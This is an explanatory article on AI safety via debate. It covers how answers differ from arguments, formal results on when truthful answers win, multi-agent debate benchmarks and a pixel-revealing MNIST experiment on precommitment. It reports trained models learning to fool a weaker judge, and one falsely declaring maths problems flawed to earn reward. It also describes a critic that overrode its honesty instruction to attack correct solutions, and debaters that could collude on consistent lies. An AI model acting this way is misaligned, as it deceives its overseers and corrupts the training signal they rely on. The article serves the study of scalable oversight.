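# Answers and arguments in AI debate: whether each debater must state its own answer

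## What counts as an answer and what counts as an argument

AI safety debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's decision about who won becomes the reward used to train the systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method, with each system opening by giving an answer to the question. Some later designs tell each debater which answer to defend, some let one system answer while the other only criticises, and some drop the shared question and have debaters defend claims. Researchers therefore differ on whether a debater needs its own answer or whether reasons and objections are enough. Their disagreement is hard to follow without distinguishing answers from arguments.

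### Why debate, and how it runs

Irving and colleagues start from the problem of supervision. For easy tasks, such as picking up a block, a person can show the system what to do. For harder tasks, the person can't demonstrate success but can recognise it. Someone who couldn't steer a simulated robot through a backflip can still see whether it did one, and the system can learn from those ratings. For some tasks, the person can neither do the work nor reliably rate it, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but the person may be equally unable to tell whether it is real, so someone has to be able to object to the objection, and so on. This leads to debate, in which two systems keep objecting to one another until what remains is simple enough for the judge to assess.

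Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a top program's move is good, but if an equally strong program plays the best reply and the two finish the game, the novice only has to count the score. Irving and colleagues hope that for questions in ordinary language, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They call this their central claim and treat it as something to test in each setting.

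The game itself has five steps:

1. Both agents receive the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange, opening answers included, and decides which agent won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

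The judge follows a plain-language instruction, such as to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. After training, the process can stop at step 2, when the system gives its answer, without running the debate.

"AI safety via debate" uses the example question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska, which tells the judge little because there may well be a better place. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so he would win if the debate stopped here. Alice then says that Bali is out because the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the judge goes back to favoring Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, so Bali is possible again. The exchange continues until one debater sees nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. It should not stop as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure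 of Bali before remembering the passport, and sure of Alaska before hearing about the faster service.

Suppose that Alice, instead of raising the passport, had said "Wait, no...Hawaii!" Then, according to Irving and colleagues, Bob should win. Hawaii may be the best of the three destinations. They themselves list, among the points a fuller discussion would cover, that it is both warm and in the United States. Alice loses anyway, because by leaving Alaska she has conceded that Bali beats it. They admit that this is unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk. Their defence is that they are describing the end of training, when both debaters already use the best arguments available, and a debater with Hawaii up her sleeve should have opened with it. (What such a rule costs a dishonest debater is a separate question.)

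### Answers from one set, arguments from another

In the vacation example, the answers and the arguments are all short remarks, so they are easy to confuse. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) defines the game mathematically and distinguishes the two. The designer fixes a set $\mathcal{A}(q)$ of legal answers to the question $q$ and, separately, a "communication language", the set of things the debaters may say while arguing. For example, a designer could allow only "yes" and "no" as answers and still let the debaters argue in full sentences.

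Both debaters first see the question and the true state of the world. In the answering phase, they simultaneously choose answers $a_1$ and $a_2$. In the argumentation phase, they take turns making arguments $x_1, x_2, \dots$ until a stopping rule ends the exchange. The judge may then run one check on the world. The debaters then receive their rewards, and the answer of the debater with the higher reward becomes the outcome of the debate. Another function measures how far that outcome is from the truth, which for many questions is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an incorrect one.

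Answers and arguments are most clearly separate in a toy version of debate that Kovařík and Carey call feature debate. The world is an endless list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the question is what value some function of that list takes, such as the probability that a certain statement is true. An answer is a number between 0 and 1. An argument reveals one entry of the list, for example that the seventh entry is 0.3. They took the idea from the first debate experiment, in which the question was which digit an image showed and the debaters argued by revealing single pixels.

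Keeping the phases apart also makes the game easier to analyse. Once both debaters have answered, the rewards depend only on what they say next, and since each hears everything the other says, the argumentation phase is a zero-sum game with perfect information, like chess. Every such game has a value, the reward a player can expect if both sides play as well as possible. So a debater choosing an answer only needs to consider $v(a,b)$, the value of the game for a debater who answers $a$ against an opponent who answers $b$. If the designer treats both debaters alike and picks at random who argues first, then $v(a,b) = -v(b,a)$, and the answering phase reduces to a table of these values with a row and a column for each legal answer.

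Suppose debaters can answer the vacation question with Hawaii, Bali or Alaska, and Hawaii beats the other two under the best arguments. Then Hawaii is the only sensible opening answer for either debater. But this ranking reflects how well a debater can defend each answer before this particular judge, and the easiest answer to defend may not be the true one. Kovařík and Carey study when the two are the same.

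Their debaters also answer simultaneously, whereas Bob hears "Alaska" before he says "Bali". Kovařík and Carey mention answering in turn as a natural extension. The order matters because an answer given second can serve as a reply to the first.

### Arguments that answer nothing

In logic, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, support another, the conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument* similarly defines it as propositions, some of which serve as reasons for another. Every argument therefore has a conclusion, so a debater who argues might seem to have given an answer.

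An argument can be complete without answering the question under debate, because its conclusion may be about something else. Alice concludes that Bali is out because the passport won't arrive in time. This rules out one destination but doesn't say where to go. Bob's reply about expedited service supports the conclusion that the passport can arrive in time, which doesn't say where to go either.

The passport supports Alaska only through premises that nobody states. *Argumentation Theory* (Lewiński and Mohammed, 2016), an encyclopedia article on the study of arguing, describes what Aristotle called an enthymeme, an argument with one premise left for the audience to fill in. Alice leaves out at least two. One is that the traveller needs a passport for Bali. The other is that the choice lies between Alaska and Bali, which follows from the rules of the game rather than from anything about travel.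 If the judge has to pick between two stated answers, ruling out Bali means choosing Alaska. If Alice had not stated an answer, the same remark would leave the judge free to go to Hawaii or stay at home. In a design where only one side answers, an objection counts against that answer without supporting any particular alternative.

A debater can also give an answer without an argument, as a trained system does if it stops after step 2. The opening moves "Alaska" and "Bali", for example, come with no reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argumentation begins only when someone who has made a claim is asked to support it or sees that it needs support.

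Irving and colleagues, however, call Bali itself a sufficient counterargument to Alaska, so here an answer also serves as an argument. This works because the question asks for the best of something and the judge can compare the candidates, so naming a better place gives a reason to reject the worse one. Most questions aren't like this. If Alice says that a long column of figures adds up to 4,112 and Bob says 4,121, neither number is a reason to doubt the other. Kovařík and Carey's formal model cleanly separates answers from arguments, but in ordinary language one word can sometimes be both.

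Irving and colleagues also give an example at the other extreme, in which a debater refutes an answer without ever offering one. Their example involves counting primes in ranges far too large to check number by number, but a small range shows how it works. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The right answer is 6. Alice says 7, and adds that 4 of them are between 1 and 8, which is true. That means she is claiming 3 primes between 9 and 16, and Bob says the error is there. Alice has to split the range again. She correctly says there are 5 primes up to 12, which leaves her claiming 2 between 13 and 16. Bob says the error is in that range. She correctly says there are 6 up to 14, so she has to find one more at 15 or 16. Whichever she names, the judge checks it and finds it is not prime.

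Over the whole exchange, the judge adds, subtracts and tests a single number. Bob wins without saying "6" or any other total. So although the paper describes a game in which both debaters state answers in the second step, it also contains a game in which one debater never answers the question.

### Doubting an answer and giving another

Lewiński and Mohammed describe argumentation as an exchange of reasons in a context of doubt or disagreement, which are different situations. According to van Eemeren and Andone, more often only one party holds an opinion and the other doubts whether to accept it. The case is more complex when both parties have a standpoint, meaning a position they put forward and defend, and each tries to convince the other or a neutral audience. Debate in the style of Irving and colleagues is this more complex kind, with the judge as the audience.

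The difference matters because it determines who has to defend a position. Under Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst's rules for reasonable discussion, a party who advances a standpoint must defend it when asked, while a party who only doubts it has nothing to defend. Aristotle's dialectic has a similar arrangement. As Lewiński and Mohammed describe it, a questioner tries to show that an answerer's position is unsustainable by getting him to contradict himself. The questioner can succeed without holding any position on the matter. One later design for AI debate, in which a critic faces a single proposer, is closer to Aristotle's dialectic than to the debate between Alice and Bob.

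Someone who hears "Bali" can ask why they should believe that Bali is best. They can also assert that Bali is not best, which is a claim that needs its own support but still doesn't tell the traveller where to go. Or they can assert that Alaska is best, which is the only one of the three responses that answers the question.

The distinction between an answer and an argument is smaller for yes-or-no questions. One question Irving and colleagues suggest is "Should we interview Eve?", asked about a résumé. A debater who asserts that "yes" is wrong has answered "no", whatever role the designer gave it. A debater can still express only doubt, since "nobody has shown that Eve is worth interviewing" is a weaker claim than "don't interview her", but a judge who has to choose between yes and no will probably treat the two alike. Experiments that use only yes-or-no questions therefore show little about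 whether a critic would do better with an answer of its own, because any critic who denies the proposer's answer already has one.

### Multi-agent debate

Multi-agent debate is a different method with nearly the same name. Several language models, often copies of one model, each write a reply to a question, read one another's replies and write new ones, usually for two or three rounds. Each reply contains both an answer and the reasoning for it. At the end, a program extracts the answer from each reply and returns the most common one, a step that *Hear Both Sides* (2026) writes as a formula. The method doesn't need a judge, and no agent wins or loses. The rounds are meant to let agents change their answers, and no agent is penalized for doing so. Because each agent receives the others' answers and reasons together, it is hard to tell whether it changed its answer because of the reasons or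 just because of how many other agents agreed.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, had five copies of a model answer questions from seven benchmarks. They compared a majority vote on the answers given before any discussion with the results after two, three and five rounds of discussion in several formats. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the vote 76.9% and the best debate format 73.8%. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. On professional medicine questions, however, every Qwen debate scored slightly above the vote, at 80.5% to 81.6% against 79.4%. These are small models from 2024, though a check with a 32-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks also found no gain over the vote.

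Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and adds one whenever a neighbour gives that answer. If the agents on average put 60% of their belief on the right answer, about 60% of the new marks will go to that answer too, so the expected share stays at 60% however many rounds they run, though it can rise or fall in individual debates. In its basic form, the tally records which answer a neighbour gave but not how good the argument for it was, so the theorem describes agents who treat each other's replies as votes. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) pairs this theorem with one by Hu and colleagues, who prove that discussion can beat voting under other assumptions.

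Discussion can also make answers worse. On CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that votes taken after discussion were always worse than votes on the first answers. On the same benchmark, Choi and colleagues' Qwen agents improved slightly after discussion and their Llama agents got worse, so the effect seems to depend on the models. None of this is evidence for or against debate before a judge, where each debater can earn reward by finding the flaw in the other's case.

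### Three meanings of "its own answer"

An agent in multi-agent debate has its own answer in an everyday sense, and that answer may change from one round to the next. Saying that a debater has its own answer can mean that it states an answer, that it chose the answer it states, or that it believes that answer.

These do not always occur together. A debater instructed to argue for Alaska states an answer it did not choose. A critic that has settled on Hawaii but attacks Bali without mentioning Hawaii has chosen an answer without stating it. A debater that opens with Bali because it is the easiest answer to defend has chosen and stated an answer it may not believe.

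The meaning of "believe" is unclear for an AI system. Roughly, what a system believes can be the answer it would give if nothing depended on convincing the judge. Kovařík and Carey avoid the difficulty by assuming that debaters see the true state of the world, so each debater knows the correct answer and knows when it is giving a false one. They allow for debaters with only partial information as an extension, which they say matters most for questions about human preferences, such as where someone should eat tonight. A debater might then defend the wrong restaurant because it mistakenly believes that restaurant is the right one.

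A designer cannot require a debater to believe its answer, because the judge sees only what the debaters say. Irving and colleagues instead hope that honesty will result from the game. If their central claim holds, then at equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing its strategy alone, both will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. A designer can, however, require a debater to state an answer or to choose one, and the four positions on whether debaters need answers differ in which of these they require.

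| Position | Must each debater state an answer? | Does each debater choose its answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Each debater picks an answer and defends it (free-choice debate) | Yes | Yes |
| The designer hands out the answers (assigned debate) | Yes | No, the designer chooses |
| One side answers, the other criticises (proposer-critic debate) | Only the proposer | Only the proposer |
| Debaters defend claims, with no shared question | No, each defends a claim | There is no answer to choose |

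The bottom row is not clear-cut, because any claim can be an answer if someone asks the right question. For example, "Bali is out" answers "Is Bali out?" Under that position, the debaters lack a common question to which their two claims would be competing answers.

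## Why the stated answer is what debate trains

The case for having each debater choose and state an answer starts from how the system is used after training, when it answers without a debate. If a traveller asks where to go, the system replies "Hawaii", though Irving and colleagues note that it could still simulate a debate on its own to improve its answer. Similarly, a system that acts, such as one operating a robot, would be trained with one debate per action, and afterwards would only compute the actions.

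On this view, the arguments exist to produce the training signal. Other methods also have parts that are used only during training. Policy gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, train a second network to make learning less noisy, and afterward use only the network that acts. Irving and colleagues cite this precedent when they ask whether debate wastes some of a model's capacity on arguing.

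A system rewarded only for giving good reasons may not learn to answer well. It might be excellent at noticing that a passport won't arrive in time and still be poor at picking a destination. The skill might carry over, but the reward doesn't ensure it. So the system people will consult needs practice at answering, with its own reward at stake, but it doesn't follow that its opponent has to answer too. If one neural network plays both debaters, it can practise answering in one role and objecting in the other.

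### Measuring the answer alone

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model in this way on competition-style maths problems. The model played two roles. As Alice, it wrote a solution ending in a final answer. As Bob, it criticised that solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

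Kenton and colleagues measured the accuracy of the answer in Alice's opening turn, before Bob spoke, which is the accuracy someone would get by stopping after the answers. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the same model trained with the same judge but without Bob, and 77.3% for training on the true answers. The gain of about two points is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak. Accuracy fell without Bob as the model learned to fool the judge, but stayed near its peak with Bob. On problems with no answer key, nobody would know when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak has a larger advantage than the two-point difference in peak accuracy.

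These results support the idea that arguments heard only in training can improve an answer given without them. They don't show that both debaters need to give answers, since Bob never gave one.

Tying the reward to the answer can also make judging harder. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, whatever the quality of her reasoning. If Bob finds a hole in her reasoning, her answer may still be right, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself. As Kenton and colleagues point out, this is much harder than checking one local error, which was supposed to be the advantage of debate.

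Letting the judge compare two answers, with no debate about them, can give a worse training signal than showing it one. In a preliminary experiment without a critic, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one the judge preferred. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw a single solution, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. The experiment leaves open whether a second answer helps when the debaters also argue.

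### How the reward reaches the answer

In Kovařík and Carey's model, if both debaters argue as well as possible, their stated answers exactly determine their rewards. The only decision left to each debater is which answer to state, so the debate reduces to a symmetric zero-sum game over answers.

In feature debate, where an answer is a number between 0 and 1 and an argument reveals one entry in a long list of numbers, the first debater's reward is

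$$u_1 = |\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|$$

and the second debater's reward is the negative of this. Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two answers, and $\hat f$ is the judge's final estimate after seeing the revealed entries, or features. Suppose the judge ends at $\hat f = 0.7$, with $a_1 = 0.6$ and $a_2 = 0.9$. The second answer is 0.2 away from the estimate and the first is 0.1 away, so the first debater gets $0.2 - 0.1 = +0.1$ and the second gets $-0.1$.

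No term in this formula rewards a good argument in itself, so an argument helps a debater only if it moves $\hat f$ towards that debater's own answer or away from the opponent's. The debater with the higher answer therefore tries to raise the estimate, and the other debater tries to lower it. The formula also doesn't include the truth, which can affect the reward only through the features that the debaters reveal.

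The best answer to state depends on where this contest ends. Let $\hat f^{\uparrow\downarrow}$ be the final estimate when the debater pushing up argues first, and $\hat f^{\downarrow\uparrow}$ the final estimate when the debater pushing down argues first. Arguing second is never a disadvantage here, so $\hat f^{\uparrow\downarrow} \le \hat f^{\downarrow\uparrow}$. Kovařík and Carey prove (their Lemma 8) that, when chance decides who argues first, the optimal answers are exactly those in the interval

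$$[\hat f^{\uparrow\downarrow},\ \hat f^{\downarrow\uparrow}].$$

A debater's reward, averaged over the two orders, is the distance of the opponent's answer from this interval minus the distance of its own. An answer inside the interval therefore can't lose on average, and it beats any answer outside.

### A true answer that loses

Suppose the correct answer to a question is the mean of three features, each of which is 0 or 1. Their true values are 1, 1 and 0, so the correct answer is $2/3$. The judge initially thinks each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others, so its estimate is 0.5. Each debater may reveal one feature.

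Revealing a 1 replaces an expected value of $1/2$ with 1. Because the feature counts for a third of the mean, the estimate rises by $1/6$. Revealing a 0 lowers it by $1/6$. The final estimate is therefore

$$\hat f = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{ones revealed} - \text{zeros revealed}}{6}.$$

If the debater pushing the estimate up goes first, it reveals a 1, and the estimate rises to $2/3$. The other debater then reveals the 0, which returns it to $1/2$. In the opposite order, the estimate falls to $1/3$ and then returns to $1/2$. Neither debater can improve on this by revealing an irrelevant feature. Both ends of the interval are 0.5, so 0.5 is the only optimal answer.

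A debater who states the truth against an opponent who says 0.5 gets

$$\left|\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\right| - \left|\tfrac12 - \tfrac23\right| = -\tfrac16.$$

The truthful debater loses even though it argues perfectly. Two of the three features support its answer, but it has time to show only one, and its opponent has time to show the only feature that supports the other answer.

The winning answer, 0.5, is also impossible, because the mean of three zeros and ones can only be 0, $1/3$, $2/3$ or 1. The debaters do better by predicting the judge's estimate than by describing the features. If a designer allowed only the four possible means as answers, $1/3$ and $2/3$ would be equally far from the judge's estimate, so the true answer would only tie with a false one. In this model, then, training pushes the stated answer towards what the arguments can establish for this judge within the limit, which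 may not be the truth.

The judge in this example is also somewhat naive. It updates correctly on each feature but ignores that the debaters chose which features to show. It learns nothing from the debaters' answers either, although debaters who can see all three features have good reason to know the mean.

### More rounds

Longer debates can remove the error. Kovařík and Carey's Proposition 9 guarantees a true answer if the question depends on no more features than each debater can reveal. Either debater can then reveal every relevant feature alone, so the opponent can't prevent the judge from learning the truth. For three features, the guarantee starts at three rounds, with each debater making one argument per round.

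The mean needs only two rounds, because the debaters reveal all three features between them. The debater who wants a high estimate reveals both ones, the other reveals the zero, and the estimate reaches $2/3$. The extra round matters for questions on which one side gains by withholding relevant features. An example is whether the number of ones among the same three features is odd. There are two ones, so the answer is no, which counts as 0. With two rounds, the debater who wants a high estimate can waste its turns on irrelevant features. The judge then learns only two of the three relevant features, and its estimate stays at 0.5 because the third could make the count odd or even.

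| Rounds | Best answer for the mean (truth: 2/3) | Best answer for "is the number of ones odd?" (truth: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0 |

Kovařík and Carey show that when a question depends on one more feature than each debater can reveal, the worst-case outcome is as wrong as possible. A debate that is one round too short can therefore be as bad as hardly debating at all.

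They also suggest that if switching who argues first changes the rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. But a small difference doesn't show that the debate tracks the truth. In the one-round example, the order makes no difference, and the best answer is still false.

Most interesting questions depend on more than three facts, and a guarantee that requires time to reveal every relevant fact would be useless for a question that depends on thousands. Feature debate is more restrictive than the real proposal because its debaters can't summarise. Irving and colleagues' debaters can make a broad claim about many facts and argue only about the part that the opponent disputes. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are critical to making debate work. Still, their toy model shows that a debate can produce a false answer even when it is at equilibrium and the arguments are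 perfect.

### Debaters who don't know the judge yet

All of this assumes that debaters argue optimally, which they don't at the start of training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier theory mostly analyses the finished game and ignores how anyone learns to play it. In their model, a Proposer states a yes-or-no answer, the Proposer and a Responder argue, and the judge announces which answer the exchange supports. The debaters don't know in advance how the judge decides, and they never see the true answers. Their success is measured by how often the stated answer is wrong.

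One of their examples shows how a wrong answer can survive. The Proposer has two possible arguments for a single question. The first leads the judge to the right answer whatever the Responder says. With the second, the judge adopts whichever answer the Responder's reply points to. The Proposer starts with a random answer and a random argument, keeps them while it wins, and tries another pair when it loses.

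If the Responder always objects, the Proposer loses 1.5 times on average before it finds the right pair. But if the Responder always plays the reply that favours the Proposer, there is a one-in-four chance that the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. It then wins, has no reason to change, and gives the wrong answer in every later round.

Such a feeble Responder is playing optimally by a standard measure, even though it looks like a cheat. Every reply loses to a Proposer with an unbeatable argument, so all Responders are equally good in the worst case. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose counting only the losses that a Responder could have avoided, which rules out the feeble strategy in this example. This correction isn't always enough, because in another problem they construct, opposed debaters who minimise avoidable losses can still be wrong half the time, while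 cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

They conclude that training debaters to cooperate might be promising. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of minimizing mistakes, and nobody in the model can observe the mistakes, so it's not clear what a designer would reward. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea because, without a prior definition of honesty, the two could agree on a consistent set of lies.

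The result about fallible judges may matter more in practice. In ordinary online learning, where a learner predicts and then sees the label, $k$ wrong labels cause roughly $k$ extra mistakes in the long run. Lechner and colleagues prove that debate can be much more sensitive to errors. For any number $d$ above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes at most $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, but on the order of $d \times k$ mistakes if the judge errs $k$ times. These are worst cases built for a proof, so we can't infer from them how often real training has this problem. But they do show that we need a separate argument that training finds the true answer, even when the true answer is optimal.

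### "No one is forced to lie"

The argument from use would still hold if a designer assigned each debater its answer. Defenders of free choice also want each debater to choose its own, because then, in Irving and colleagues' phrase, "no one is forced to lie". Both debaters may give the same answer, so if Alice has already given the best one, Bob can repeat it, whereas forced advocacy would make him defend a worse one. Neither debater is given the role of fooling the judge. Irving and colleagues like this partly because they don't want to train systems explicitly for deception, and partly because nobody can specify in advance what fooling the judge would mean.

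Kenton and colleagues' experiment shows what can happen without that choice. In some runs, they told Bob to be an "Honest Broker", whose first duty was to the truth and who should confirm Alice's solution if it was correct. But his reward was still the share of votes Alice didn't get, so confirming a correct solution lowered his reward. Early in training, Bob often conceded. By late training, the reward had overridden the instruction, and he rarely did. He attacked skipped steps and quibbled over wording just as much as a Bob told to find the strongest evidence against Alice.

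In a free-choice debate, Bob could instead agree with Alice when she is correct. Under Kovařík and Carey's reward, two debaters with the same answer each get 0, so Bob isn't penalized for agreeing. This suggests that free choice would remove one incentive to attack true answers, although Kenton and colleagues didn't test it. They tried letting debates end in a draw, and in preliminary runs this did no better than training without a critic. That result is a reason to doubt that letting debaters agree is enough, though a draw isn't the same as each debater stating its own answer.

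A debater that is free to choose its answer may still have a reason to lie. In the three-feature example, both debaters are free to say $2/3$, but either one gains by switching to 0.5. The judge and the rules of argument set the incentives, and if those favour a false answer, a debater will learn to choose it. Irving and colleagues concede that training a superhuman system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They reply that an opponent is there to point out the deception, but whether that is enough depends on whether lies are harder to defend than to refute.

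In their own experiments, Irving and colleagues made one player honest and the other a liar, so they didn't test whether debaters who are free to choose will choose honesty. They reasoned that if honesty beats every liar, a fully trained debater would choose to be honest. This is a sensible way to measure which strategy is stronger, but it leaves out how a debater learns to be honest. Irving and colleagues also worry that during training, both debaters might become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. Whichever debater goes back to lying first would then win.

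Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by matching debaters from one stage of training against opponents from slightly earlier and later stages, and found no clear sign of them. But their Bob was always rewarded for objecting, so he never got out of practice at it, as he might in free-choice debate.

### Answering that nobody can tell

Debate can't establish the answer to some questions, such as whether a coin landed heads when nobody ever reveals the coin. If the rules accept only "heads" and "tails", at least one debater, and perhaps both, must claim more than it can show whenever the two disagree. Letting debaters choose their own answers helps here only if they may answer "this cannot be determined".

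Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance, provided the debater successfully argues for it. Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob then has to find an advantage of Bali that Alaska doesn't offset with one the judge considers incomparable to it. If he finds one, Alice's claim of ignorance fails like any other bad answer.

They also describe a test with a clearer result. Suppose the question is who wins a certain board game position under best play, and the debate allows only 100 moves. Alice says that the game will take too long to settle. The debaters then play from that position, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold on. If Bob wins within 100 moves, the question was answerable, and if he can't, Alice has justified her answer. Alice has to show that best play leads to a long game, not just that long games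 exist. In Go, a professional game seldom lasts more than 400 moves, although mathematicians have constructed games with more than $10^{47}$ moves.

Feature debate has no separate way to say "I can't tell". When two rounds are too few to settle whether the number of ones is odd, the best answer is 0.5. Kovařík and Carey count this as an error of $1/2$, since the truth is 0. Someone deciding whether to trust the outcome might call 0.5 the most honest answer available. The best answer to the one-round question about the mean was also 0.5, but there it concealed an ordinary mistake. To tell these cases apart, a designer would need to allow "I can't tell" as a separate answer with its own standard of proof.

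A debater may learn to claim ignorance whenever it is unsure of winning. Under the feature-debate reward, a cautious debater that can't predict what estimate the arguments will lead the judge to would answer 0.5, because that answer can miss the estimate by at most 0.5, while an answer of 0 or 1 can miss by 1.

A debater can lose points for such caution if its opponent states its own answer. If the arguments will bring the judge to 0.9, the opponent can state 0.9 and take 0.4 from the debater who said 0.5. This is a good reason to require a definite answer from both sides, because a critic who only raises doubts would help the debater who says that nobody can know. However, the penalty works only if the opponent can predict where the arguments will bring the judge. Two equally uncertain debaters could both say 0.5, get 0 each and have no reason to learn more.

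It also depends on a judge who doesn't reward vagueness. Irving and colleagues call this a balance issue, since debate is useless if the best strategy is to argue that we can never know anything for certain. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained Alice without a critic. One way she earned high reward for wrong answers was to declare the problem flawed, even though her instructions said that every problem was solvable. She still did this occasionally with Bob objecting. This is easy to catch on maths problems with an answer key. Elsewhere, people would notice if a system claimed not to know so often that it was useless. But they might not notice if it confidently answered a question it should have declined and its opponent couldn't convince the judge of that.

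## What committing to an answer takes away from a dishonest debater

Rewarding a stated answer only works if the debater has to keep it. A dishonest debater that has named a false answer must defend it against objections chosen to defeat it. If it hadn't named an answer, it could wait to see which wrong answer the objections don't rule out, and then argue for that one. The rule that makes Alice lose when she switches from Alaska to Hawaii penalizes an honest debater that thinks of a better answer late in the debate, but it also stops a dishonest debater from switching to another false answer.

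### Nine lies about one digit

In 2018, language models were too weak to hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Only the two players see the whole image. They take turns revealing one pixel of the pen stroke, up to a total of 4 or 6, and the judge decides from those pixels alone. A player can't lie about a pixel but can choose pixels that mislead the judge.

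The judge was a small neural network. Irving and colleagues trained it beforehand to name the digit from a few random stroke pixels, then stopped training it. It was correct 48.2% of the time with 4 pixels and 59.4% with 6. In each game, they assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie.

The players were not trained. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many continuations of a game and favours the moves that have gone well so far. For each move, they tried 10,000 continuations and checked how the judge would score the pixels at the end of each one. They could therefore predict the judge's reaction fairly well, as most of the theory assumes debaters can.

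Irving and colleagues compared two versions of the game. Without precommitment, the judge picks the most likely of the ten digits, and the liar wins if that pick is wrong. With precommitment, both players name a digit before either reveals a pixel, and the player whose digit the judge scores higher wins. To measure how well the liar could do, the researchers ran nine games for each image, one for each possible lie, and counted a win for the liar if any of the nine lies succeeded.

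| Pixels | First to move | Honest wins without precommitment | Honest wins with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Taking the best of nine noisy results overstates how well the liar does, so Irving and colleagues averaged three runs for each lie. Without this correction, the precommitment averages would be 83.8% and 87.7%, so the correction explains little of the difference.

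OpenAI, where the work was done, reported on its website that debate with six pixels raised accuracy from the classifier's 59.4% to 88.9%. About half of that gain comes from precommitment. Debate without it reaches 74.4%, 15 points above the judge on random pixels, and precommitment adds another 14.5. Precommitment matters more with four pixels, where debate alone adds 11.5 points and precommitment adds another 25.5. An honest player does better with four pixels against a committed liar than with six against an uncommitted one.

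Precommitment also makes the order of play less important. In the four-pixel game, the honest player gains 17.4 points by moving second if the liar is uncommitted, but only 2.9 if the liar is committed. The second player also makes the last move, which may matter more when the liar is uncommitted because the liar can use it to push the judge towards whichever wrong digit is still plausible.

Some lies still succeeded in the six-pixel game, and most of them claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because players could reveal only pixels in the stroke. Even an honest player who knew in advance that the opponent would claim an 8 couldn't disprove it by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

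### What the comparison mixes

Precommitment holds the liar to one digit and also narrows the judge's choice. The judge compares only the two debaters' digits and ignores the other eight. Without precommitment, the liar wins if the judge picks any of the nine wrong digits, including ones the liar never tried to suggest. This seems to make the game easier for the liar even if it argues for the same digit throughout.

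For this judge, however, removing precommitment is equivalent to letting the liar name its digit last. Suppose both players had to name a digit, but the liar could wait until every pixel was showing. It would name the wrong digit with the highest score, and it would win exactly when that digit scored higher than the true one. A judge choosing among all ten digits gets it wrong in the same cases. The experiment therefore does measure the value of making the liar name its digit first.

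Commitment helps the honest player because it leaves only one lie to refute. Suppose the image is a 4, the pixels revealed so far also fit a 9 or a 1, and the honest player has the last move. It can reveal a pixel that rules out the 9 or one that rules out the 1, but no single pixel rules out both. If the liar hasn't committed to an answer, the honest player loses either way. If the liar committed to 9 or 1 at the start, the honest player rules out that digit and wins.

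This advantage has two parts. The liar can't switch digits, and the honest player knows which digit to argue against. The experiment doesn't separate the two, because Irving and colleagues only tested open declarations. Having the liar write its digit in a sealed envelope could separate them, since that would commit the liar to a digit without revealing it to the honest player.

The result also depends on the judge never reading the declarations, which affect who wins but not how the network scores the pixels. A human judge who hears "it's a 9" may start seeing a 9, so precommitment could help a liar by suggesting its answer early. A test on a network like this one can't detect that effect.

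### Later tests of commitment

Later work hasn't settled how much commitment itself contributes. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study with human debaters, every debater argued for an assigned answer, so the study had no uncommitted group to compare with.

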